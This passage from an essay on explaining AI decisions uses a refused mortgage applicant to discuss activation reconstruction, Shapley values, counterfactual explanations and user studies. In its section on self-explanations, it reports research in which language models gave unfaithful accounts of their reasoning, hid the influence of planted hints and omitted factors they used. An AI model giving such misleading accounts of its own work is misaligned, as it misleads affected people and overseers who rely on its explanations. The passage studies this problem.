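where *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average over many inputs, and the double bars with the 2 mean squaring the differences and adding them up. Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 2, their averages are 2 and 1, and the reconstruction gives 4 and 2. The top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 9 + 1 = 10, so the score is 0.9. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

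If the bank used this method on the language model it tried in place of SmartCredit, it might get the description "a self-employed applicant who rents a flat near the university", with a score of 0.9. The description could still be wrong, because the activations might represent that Lucie arrived recently. If most recent arrivals in the bank's files are self-employed and rent near the university, the part of the program that reads the description could learn to turn it into the activations for a recent arrival. It would then reconstruct the original activations very well from the wrong description.

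The writing and reading parts of the program could also come to use words in their own way. Training that rewards only good reconstruction doesn't penalise them for using "rents" differently from people, as long as both use it consistently. The case of "lack" makes this a realistic worry, since that word also worked for a model without meaning the same thing to people. In the extreme case, the program could write out all the activations digit by digit, which would get a perfect score without helping anyone understand them. Researchers can test for some of this by rewording a description without changing what it means to people. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the information was in the choice of words rather than their ordinary meaning.

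A description can also score well while leaving out something important. In the experiments on Claude's J-space, a part of a concept's representation that made up only 6–7% of the variation influenced the model's answers far more than the rest did. A reconstruction that left out only this part would score about 0.93, so the bank should put the reconstructed activations back into the model and check whether it still refuses Lucie. If the model now approves her, the description has lost something that mattered to the decision.

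Passing that test would show that the text contained what the model needed to reach its verdict, but it wouldn't rule out the mistake about the flat near the university. To check for that mistake, the bank would have to see whether the pattern appears in recent arrivals who live elsewhere or in tenants near the university who have lived in the country all their lives. A poor score might mean that the model uses a concept for which we have no words, or only that the program is bad at describing things.

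### Borrowing the concept from the machine

People often use words they don't fully understand, as Putnam did with "elm" and Burge's patient did with "arthritis", because they can rely on others who know more. The last chapter of *Making AI Intelligible* considers whether AI systems could take over the experts' role in determining what words mean. If they could, a loan officer who said that Lucie was an SC-risk might be using SmartCredit's concept, as a patient uses a doctor's.

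The officer could then use the term "SC-risk" to say true or false things, and could learn from other people's research on SC-risks. Suppose 9% of SC-risks default, compared with 4% of other borrowers with similar incomes and debts. The officer could know this and set the interest rate accordingly without having any idea what SC-risks have in common.

If "SC-risk" just means anyone SmartCredit marks as one, the label can never be wrong, and Lucie has no way to argue that she isn't an SC-risk. "Arthritis" is different because it stands for a disease, which doctors can misdiagnose. To work the same way, "SC-risk" would have to stand for some property of borrowers that SmartCredit detects, sometimes incorrectly. SmartCredit could then have mislabelled Lucie, but if nobody can identify the property without SmartCredit, it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

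Burge's patient can also learn from his doctor, and can get a second opinion if he doubts what he hears. He already knows a good deal about arthritis, such as that it is painful and common in old people. An officer who borrows SmartCredit's concept has no comparable way to improve his understanding of it. He can only submit more applications and look at the results. The engineers might also retrain SmartCredit, which could change what "SC-risk" stands for without anyone noticing.

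Borrowing a concept in this way therefore lets people refer to something, and perhaps gives them some knowledge about it, but very little understanding. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that their new words let people refer to a machine's concept before they understand it.

Even if SmartCredit counted as part of the officer's mind, that wouldn't help Lucie. *Making AI Intelligible* connects its discussion with the extended mind, the idea that things outside a person's head can be part of that person's thinking. The usual example is a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook he always carries. An officer who always had SmartCredit at hand could sort new applicants into SC-risks and others, so perhaps he and SmartCredit together would have the concept. But the man can read his notebook and tell us what is written in it, whereas the officer still couldn't tell Lucie what makes someone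 an SC-risk.

### When nobody can describe the pattern

If all of this fails, the engineers may still know a lot about the pattern. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation (saying which one is under study) from interpreting it (saying what it represents). The engineers can designate the pattern by giving its location in the network and how to measure it. They can find out which applicants it appears for, which other patterns it resembles, and what happens to the score when they change it. Pierucci and colleagues don't present a confirmed example of a representation that people cannot interpret.

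Setting the pattern to zero may not remove it, because zero could be a highly unusual value that disrupts the whole network. Replacing Lucie's value with one typical of otherwise similar applicants would be better. The engineers should also make random changes of the same size elsewhere in the activations. If her score rises from 550 to 620 when they replace the pattern, but random changes move it by only about five points, the pattern probably affected her score. Anyone who tries hundreds of patterns will find some that seem important by luck, so the engineers should confirm the result on applications they didn't use in the search.

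The bank could then truthfully tell Lucie that a pattern it cannot describe took about 70 points off her score, and that she would otherwise have passed the threshold of 600. It could tell her how often past borrowers with the pattern had defaulted, and whether the pattern was more common among newcomers. It could also try changes to her application and report which ones made the pattern disappear. If adding the records from her old bank worked, she could add them immediately, even though nobody knew what the pattern meant.

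The bank should not give the pattern the nearest familiar name. If 70% of the people who have it also have irregular incomes, a letter blaming Lucie's "irregular income" would look like a normal explanation. She might give up freelance work because of it, even though she could be among the 30% who don't have irregular incomes.

The bank also has to decide whether to keep using the pattern. The engineers can score old applications with the pattern replaced in every one, and see how much worse SmartCredit becomes at predicting repayment. If it hardly gets worse, the bank has no good reason to hold against Lucie something nobody can explain to her. If it gets much worse, the pattern probably reflects something real about borrowers, and dropping it would mean more bad loans. The bank could still have an officer decide cases like Lucie's, where the pattern alone makes the difference between acceptance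 and refusal. He would have to decide from the applicant's documents without seeing the score, because otherwise he would probably just follow it.

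## Turning a model's internal causes into reasons a person can use

A pattern that takes 70 points off Lucie's score is a cause of the bank's refusal to lend to her, but it may not be a reason for it. A power cut at the bank could also have caused a refusal, but it wouldn't have counted against lending her money. Lucie asked for considerations she could understand and dispute, so the bank has to turn whatever affected her score into a reason it can defend.

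### Which reasons the bank owes Lucie

Philosophers use "reason" in at least three senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she was unfaithful. A **normative reason** counts in favour of doing something. Othello had none for killing Desdemona, since she was faithful. A **motivating reason** is one for which a person acts, and Othello's was her supposed infidelity. An **explanatory reason** helps to explain what the person did. Othello's false belief explains the murder, but his motivating reason was the supposed infidelity, not the fact that he believed in it.

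Two missed payments would be a normative reason against lending to Lucie, though large savings might outweigh it. The bank's motivating reason for refusing her was that she scored below 600. If an earlier arrival date would have raised her score above 600, her arrival date is an explanatory reason for the refusal, whether or not it is a good ground for refusing her.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason, and that the bank can't satisfy her by pointing to a reliable algorithm that nobody understands. They argue that reasons require content. A justification needs a claim to justify, so SmartCredit's output must mean that Lucie is a high risk before anyone can ask for a justification of that claim. Whatever justifies the claim, such as the fact that she missed two payments, also has content. They admit that this simplifies a complicated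 debate, and that they haven't given Lucie a way to get a justification from SmartCredit.

The argument works best for motivating reasons. Othello acted on an infidelity that never happened, so it could have moved him only because he represented it. The argument is weaker for normative reasons, which most philosophers take to be facts. If Lucie missed two payments, that fact counts against lending to her even if no computer represents it, and the bank can cite it in its own words. Explanatory reasons don't need content either. An unnamed pattern in SmartCredit can explain her score, just as ice on the road can explain a crash.

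So there can be explanatory reasons for a network's output no matter how little the network understands. Whether a network can have motivating reasons is much less clear. It would have to represent that Lucie missed payments and also treat this as counting against her. A pattern that passed all of Harding's tests would show only that the network represents the missed payments.

Lucie needs a normative reason, one that counts against lending to her, and it must also have made a difference to the bank's decision. If a government taxes sugary drinks because its ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones, the tax may still reduce child obesity. That is a good reason for the tax, but citizens who heard only that reason would be badly misinformed about their government. If SmartCredit marked Lucie down for arriving recently, the bank could search her file afterwards and cite the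 missed payments it found there. Proving that she had made those payments would then not get her a mortgage, and the bank would go on refusing newcomers who had never missed one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable but mistaken belief can give someone a normative reason to act. Bernard Williams imagined a man whose glass contains petrol, although he reasonably believes it is gin and tonic. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it, while perspectivists hold that his belief gives him one. If a clerk had wrongly recorded two of Lucie's payments as missed, the two sides would also disagree about whether the bank had a reason to refuse her. But both should want the bank to tell her which payments it counted as missed, so that she can correct the record.

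### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Suppose Lucie also applies to a smaller lender, whose model uses only two facts about her:

$$\text{risk} = 0.2 + 0.3L + 0.1D + 0.2LD$$

*L* is 1 for people with a low income and 0 for everyone else, and *D* is 1 for people who have made late payments. The last term adds 0.2 for people with both problems. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.55. Lucie has both problems, so her risk is 0.8 and the lender refuses her.

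**Feature attribution** divides credit or blame for a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory about how partners should divide their joint earnings. We start with an applicant who has neither of Lucie's problems and whose risk is 0.2, then add the problems one at a time and record how much each adds to the risk. These amounts depend on the order in which we add the problems, so we average over all the orders.

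| Order | Low income adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Late payments first | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The averages add up to 0.6, the difference between Lucie's risk and the other applicant's. For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

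where *F* is the set of all inputs, *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have Lucie's values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with each new input, so SHAP, the most popular software for this, usually approximates the answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a faster method for models built from decision trees.

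A **counterfactual explanation** describes what would have had to change for the output to change. If Lucie had a higher income and the same late payments, her risk would be 0.3. If she had the same income and no late payments, it would be 0.5. Either change alone would get her the loan.

Both explanations are correct, though Lucie could easily think they conflict, since low income gets twice as much blame as late payments but fixing either problem would be enough. The attribution divides between the two problems the 0.6 by which her risk exceeds that of someone with neither. The counterfactual explanation identifies which changes would bring her risk below 0.55. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.4, removing the late payments would no longer be enough, but the attributions would still be 0.4 and 0.2 because they are calculated without the threshold.

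We could instead divide up the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. Low income and late payments would then get 0.5 each, because the lender refuses only people who have both. The result also depends on whom we compare Lucie with. If we chose someone who has a low income but pays on time, late payments would account for all of the difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices like these, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A lender that tells Lucie her income was the main factor should at least tell her whom it compared her with.

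Neither explanation justifies the lender's rule. If *L* stood for having recently arrived in the country, all the numbers would be the same, including the 0.4, but the rule might be indefensible. To justify the original rule, the lender would need evidence that about 80% of borrowers with both problems default, and an argument for setting the threshold at 0.55. It would also have to defend counting a low income against people who could afford this loan. An attribution of 0.4 measures how far a fact moved the model's estimate, which may be very different from how strongly that fact counts against lending.

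### When attribution methods disagree

Engineers can choose from many attribution methods, which can give different results for the same output. A simple alternative to Shapley values is to remove each of Lucie's problems separately and see how far her risk falls. This gives 0.5 for low income and 0.3 for late payments. These add up to 0.8, more than the 0.6 being explained, because both figures include the extra 0.2 from having both problems. Shapley values split that 0.2 equally between the two problems.

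With more inputs, methods can also disagree about which facts mattered most. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of data scientists said they had come across this in their everyday work. If one method ranks Lucie's income first and another ranks her late payments first, an engineer may have little basis for choosing between them and could be tempted to pick whichever is easier to defend.

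*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. Customers would then get fewer conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tests several methods on features that sparse autoencoders found inside a language model. The researchers also changed the features directly to measure their real effects. Agreement between the methods did not predict whether they matched those effects. The methods were much better than chance at finding signs of sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but they failed to locate deletions. If credit models are similar, attributions could miss that Lucie was hurt by something absent from her file, such as a domestic credit history.

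The choice of model also causes problems. In the table below, formula A is the lender's own. Formula B swaps the weights on low income and late payments, and formula C is 0.2 + 0.5*L* + 0.3*D* − 0.2*LD*.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither problem | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Risk with low income only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Risk with late payments only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk with both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
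| Shapley value of low income | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of late payments | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Formulas A and B make the same decision about every possible applicant, but Lucie's income counts most against her in A, and her late payments count most in B. This happens with real models too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks that make equivalent predictions. In one experiment that trained every model on the same data, attributions matched perfectly between models of the same kind but often differed between models of different kinds. The study also found considerable variation among neural networks, which its main theorem doesn't explain. When a bank picks one of several equally accurate models, it therefore also picks the explanation its customers will receive, probably without meaning to.

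### What attributions can't tell her

Formulas A and C give the same attributions, but if Lucie had the late payments removed from her record, she would get the loan under A, with a risk of 0.5, and be refused again under C, with a risk of 0.7. Someone who knew only the attributions couldn't tell her which would happen.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, as 0.4 and 0.2 did. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, meet both conditions. The paper shows that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who uses such attributions to infer how the model behaves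 may do no better than random guessing.

Suppose two models predict risk from debt alone, and both give a risk of 0.2 to people with no debt and 0.8 to Lucie, who owes €40,000. Any complete attribution method has to attribute the whole 0.6 difference to her debt in both cases. In one model, risk rises steadily with debt, so paying off €10,000 would lower hers to 0.65. In the other, risk climbs to 0.95 at €30,000 and then falls, so paying off €10,000 would raise it to 0.95. Lucie therefore can't tell from the attribution whether paying off €10,000 would lower her predicted risk.

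The proof requires inputs that can take many values, such as an amount of debt, so it doesn't strictly apply to the lender's yes-or-no formula. The comparison between A and C raises a similar problem, though. The proof also concerns the worst case. Many models may respond to debt fairly regularly, and attributions could then be a decent guide to their behaviour. But the bank can't tell from the attributions alone whether it has such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend working out exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. If Lucie asks whether paying off €10,000 would help, the bank can change that figure in her application and look at the score.

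*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and suggests dividing the output among groups of inputs. The lender could attribute 0.3 to Lucie's low income, 0.1 to her late payments and 0.2 to the combination. She could then work out that removing the late payments would remove both the 0.1 and the 0.2. This is clearly better than Shapley values for two inputs, but many inputs form far too many groups to report, so someone has to choose among them.

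Critics of SHAP think its scores can mislead people about which inputs matter at all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews many such cases, including some with models whose outputs change smoothly. Averaging can also hide a large effect. Suppose low income raised the risk by 0.3 for people who pay on time and lowered it by 0.3 for people who pay late. The Shapley value of low income for Lucie would be zero, even though a higher income would raise her risk by 0.3. Such a model would be strange, but an explanation ought to show people that.

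### Whether she can make the change

Lucie can't go back and pay on time, so "you would have got the loan without the late payments" may be true but useless to her. Knowing how long the lender will count them against her would be more helpful. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) uses records of how people's circumstances changed over time to limit counterfactual explanations to changes similar to those seen before. Even a plausible change may be impossible for a particular person. Many people increase their income by a fifth, for example, but someone caring for a sick parent may not be able to.

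American lenders commonly use SHAP or a similar method to choose which facts to mention when they refuse someone a loan. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines how well this helps people get accepted later. In one test, 41.0% of the people the model refused could have changed its decision by changing a single fact, and 36.8% needed to change two or more together. The other 22.2% had no way to change the decision. A letter naming the most important factors would mislead this last group if they took it as advice. The lender should instead tell them that nothing they can do will help, because they could otherwise spend years trying.

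The wording of a counterfactual explanation also matters. "You would have got the loan if your income had been €3,500" means only that this particular income would have worked, while "You would have got it if your income had been different" suggests that any other income would have, including a lower one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats these as different standards for a counterfactual explanation and proves that no method can satisfy every standard people might reasonably want. Lucie would benefit most from a specific change that she could actually make and that the lender had tested.

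### Explanations that models give of themselves

A language model can write its own explanation in plain English, but these methods are still needed because that explanation can be wrong. When the bank tried a language model, the explanation cited Lucie's unstable income, even though the model's decision depended on her arrival date. Researchers have found similar mismatches in real models.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, so checking the answer wouldn't have revealed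 that the explanation didn't match the calculation. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Anthropic cautions that its method shows only part of the model's workings, so the real calculation may have been more complicated.

Looking inside a model like this takes a lot of work, and researchers more often test explanations by planting hints. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that models would take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then justify it on other grounds in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without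 a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

These rates shouldn't be applied to other models or tasks without further testing. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. One study it covers found that three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary language models, but that study used only hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. The results also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. For example, a model might write, "The professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself," and then argue for B. This response mentions the professor without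 acknowledging that the suggestion affected the answer.

Models can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers to ordinary questions. A bank could do the same by asking its model whether Lucie is a safer borrower than her brother, and then, in a new conversation, whether her brother is safer than Lucie. If the model says yes both times, with a good argument each time, something other than those arguments probably produced the answers, perhaps a tendency to say yes. In this study, models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

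Other researchers cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same however much they damage the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on it. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered but could still have been incomplete. Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

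A model's reasoning and its final answer can also differ, a problem that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies in models whose weights are public. The bank's model might mention Lucie's arrival date in its reasoning but leave it out of her letter. An auditor who read only the letters would miss this, so the bank should keep the reasoning too. Even if the reasoning doesn't mention the date, the model may still have used it.

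METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be very informative even if it isn't entirely faithful. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps must contain some of the real work. This is reassuring for long, difficult tasks. But marking down a newcomer is easy, and a model could do it without writing anything about it.

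### How people compare

People also give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised its knit or its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what would be sensible, without observing what caused their behaviour.

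This resembles Haiku's account of its addition, which was also a sensible description of how someone might have done the sum. In the same way, a loan officer could sincerely give a mistaken reason for refusing Lucie.

In one respect the bank can check a model more easily than it can check the officer. It can rerun Lucie's application with an earlier arrival date, and the first run won't affect the second unless someone has given the model a record of it. The officer would remember her file. The bank could show different versions of the file to many officers, which would reveal whether officers in general are biased against newcomers, but not why this officer refused her.

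However, the officer's stated reason can become a real one, even if it was false when he gave it. After telling Lucie that two late payments were too many, he may feel that he has to refuse the next applicant with two, and a colleague can complain if he doesn't. A letter to Lucie from a language model has no similar effect on how the model decides other cases, unless someone includes the letter in later prompts or uses it for training. If the bank wants late payments to count equally against everyone, it will have to put this in its lending rules and test whether the model's decisions follow them.

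## Testing whether people understand the model

An explanation can be faithful to SmartCredit and still leave its reader unable to use it, so someone has to test it on people. Suppose the bank writes Lucie a letter with reasons that did lower her score, and the letter seems clear to her. Her brother then asks whether she would have got the mortgage with smaller debts, and she doesn't know.

### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

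The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand, but psychologists have good evidence that the answers are unreliable. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Their initial overestimate is called the illusion of explanatory depth, and it was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Lucie could make the same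 mistake if she knew which debt to pay off and thought this meant she knew how SmartCredit had scored her.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found that people who read explanations of a credit model overestimated how well they understood it. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. SHAP values showed how much each fact in a request had raised or lowered that risk. The 107 online participants rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only the predictions, and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then wrote down how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions. On average they got 2.66 right, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. After seeing their scores, they rated their understanding at 3.64, lower than before they had seen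 any explanations.

In this online group, neither the writing nor the questions lowered the ratings significantly, so most people seem to have noticed the problem only when they saw their marks. Another 40 people, who took part with a moderator present and spent longer on the writing, became less confident at that stage. But nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

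Chatbots may make the illusion of understanding worse. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on 102 university students, reports that AI explanations increase the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

### Four tasks that could replace the question

Researchers can instead give people a task that should be hard to do without understanding the model. Each task below tests a different kind of understanding, and people can sometimes succeed at it without that understanding.

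| Task | Example for Lucie | What success suggests | How she could succeed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output on a new case | Would SmartCredit accept her brother? | She has a rule that gives the model's results | She guesses what a sensible bank would do |
| Predict the effect of a change | Would she have passed with half the debt? | She knows what her own score depended on | The letter mentions that exact change |
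| Spot an error | Is this score a mistake? | She knows what the model does and enough about borrowers to see where it goes wrong | She distrusts every score |
| Contest the decision | Can she get the refusal overturned? | She can turn what she knows into a reason the bank accepts | The bank gives in to anyone who complains |

Researchers call the first two tasks forward and counterfactual simulation, and both measure simulatability in its looser sense. The last task is the hardest to define. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) contrasts this with helping people get a better decision next time. Advising Lucie to halve her debts assumes that the bank was right to refuse her in her circumstances at the time. If she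 contests the refusal, she is claiming that she would have repaid the mortgage even in those circumstances, and the advice does little to support that claim.

Researchers also disagree about whether Lucie has to understand the model to contest its decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, treats understanding how the model works and why it reached its decision as a precondition. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that information about the model's uncertainty could help someone get a decision overturned, even though it isn't really an explanation. If the bank admitted that a score of 550 could easily have been 610, Lucie would have a strong argument without knowing anything about how SmartCredit works. A successful appeal is therefore good evidence that the bank gave her useful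 information, but weaker evidence that she understood the model.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The first and third tasks can give opposite results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Each person got a model that used either two facts about each apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always predicted the same price, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

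People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its workings hidden, although copying the model would have made everyone more accurate on average.

The third measure was whether people noticed a bad prediction. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

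A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked what was unusual about the apartment. A loan officer with SmartCredit's weights on his screen might similarly overlook that a clerk had entered Lucie's monthly income as her yearly income. The experiments tested only one kind of model, though, and only on apartment prices, and an experienced officer might do better than the laypeople who took part.

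Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, concentrated on prediction and tried to stop people from succeeding without understanding:

- They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained, or on altered versions of them, because many explanations give away the answer.
- They measured accuracy before and after people saw the explanations.
- The model was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the true answer didn't help.
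- People had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by covering only a few easy cases.

Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews, and the other predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, raised the students' accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points, from 71%. Comparing each case with a similar typical one raised their accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points. Hase and Bansal found no other clear improvement in 20 overlapping comparisons, and at the usual 5% standard about one would look positive by chance even if no method worked. They also found no evidence that students predicted better with the explanations they rated highly.

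Spotting an error is much harder for people who don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some versions of the model relied on an irrelevant cue that the researchers had planted in the training photographs. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible cues, but not the other.

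Without explanations, the median rating for a defective model was 4 in both groups. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median fell to 3 among people who didn't know about the cues, so the explanations made them more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who did know, one method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much a model relies on concepts the user names, so the user must already have a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with another way of evaluating explanations and argued that some may reveal unknown cues. Even so, a bank shouldn't assume that its employees will discover a penalty on newcomers just because they have explanations to read.

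### When people can't rely on what they already know

Everyone in these studies knew something about apartments, films or dogs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by using meaningless wavy lines. A simulated AI put lines with a certain peak in class A and lines with a certain valley in class B. Random bumps hid both features, and a coloured band marked the part of the line that had mattered. For some participants, the researchers moved the band so that it only partly covered the right place. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

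| How much of the right place the band covered | Average correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations were almost useless when the band covered 70% or less of the right place. At 85% they still helped some people, and the study couldn't determine whether they were worse than perfect ones. The 69% average for perfectly accurate explanations combines people who did very well with many who did hardly better than chance. Some people predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern. If Lucie did that, she could work out whether to apply again but would give the wrong grounds in a complaint.

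People's ratings of the explanations matched their test results only when the explanations were fully correct. Outside an experiment, readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether their sense of having understood it is reliable.

### When a language model writes the explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that language models gave of their own answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth report that the explanations improved these predictions. When language models made the predictions instead, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15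 for a stronger one.

An explanation that helps people predict GPT-4's answers about Aristotle may give them more information about Aristotle than about GPT-4. *ALMANACS* (2023) points out that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation can help people predict its answers even if the writer knew nothing about the model's internals. Someone who learns that laptops are a recent invention can predict what a competent model will say about Plato and a laptop. Similarly, a letter explaining that large debts make mortgages hard to repay would help Lucie predict the decisions of any sensible lender, but not SmartCredit's decisions when they aren't sensible.

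*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, which should be harder to predict from general knowledge. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not help any of five other language models predict their behaviour. After training, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

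In that experiment, models made the predictions instead of people. This is cheap, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends it by citing evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is. But the gains in the other two studies depended on how strong the predictor was, and nobody knows which model would predict as Lucie does. If people's judgements of usefulness are unreliable, the correlation is also weak support for using models in their place.

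Another shortcut is to measure how well people do the model's task. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom to trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, and the paper concludes that they improved human understanding of the results. But volunteers who just adopted the model's conclusions would also have improved if the model was usually right.

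People who adopt a model's conclusions do badly when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked users whether explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They most often said yes to justifications produced separately from the model's reasoning, and least often, 56.5% of the time, to the reasoning itself. Users found 72.4% of explanations that argued both for and against the answer helpful, and in those cases they were best at telling right answers from wrong ones. A letter that also gave the case for lending to Lucie might therefore be more useful to her than one that only defended the refusal.

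Much other research still measures people's impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations from language models increased people's self-rated understanding and trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, also examines trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong, without making them significantly better at the task.

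Researchers have paid less attention to people in Lucie's position than to people who use models to judge others. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked laypeople to imagine receiving decisions about themselves, and its examples include a retired woman whose bank refuses her a loan to renovate her home. But it studied what participants thought of the explanations and didn't establish whether they could have used them.

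### A test for Lucie's letter

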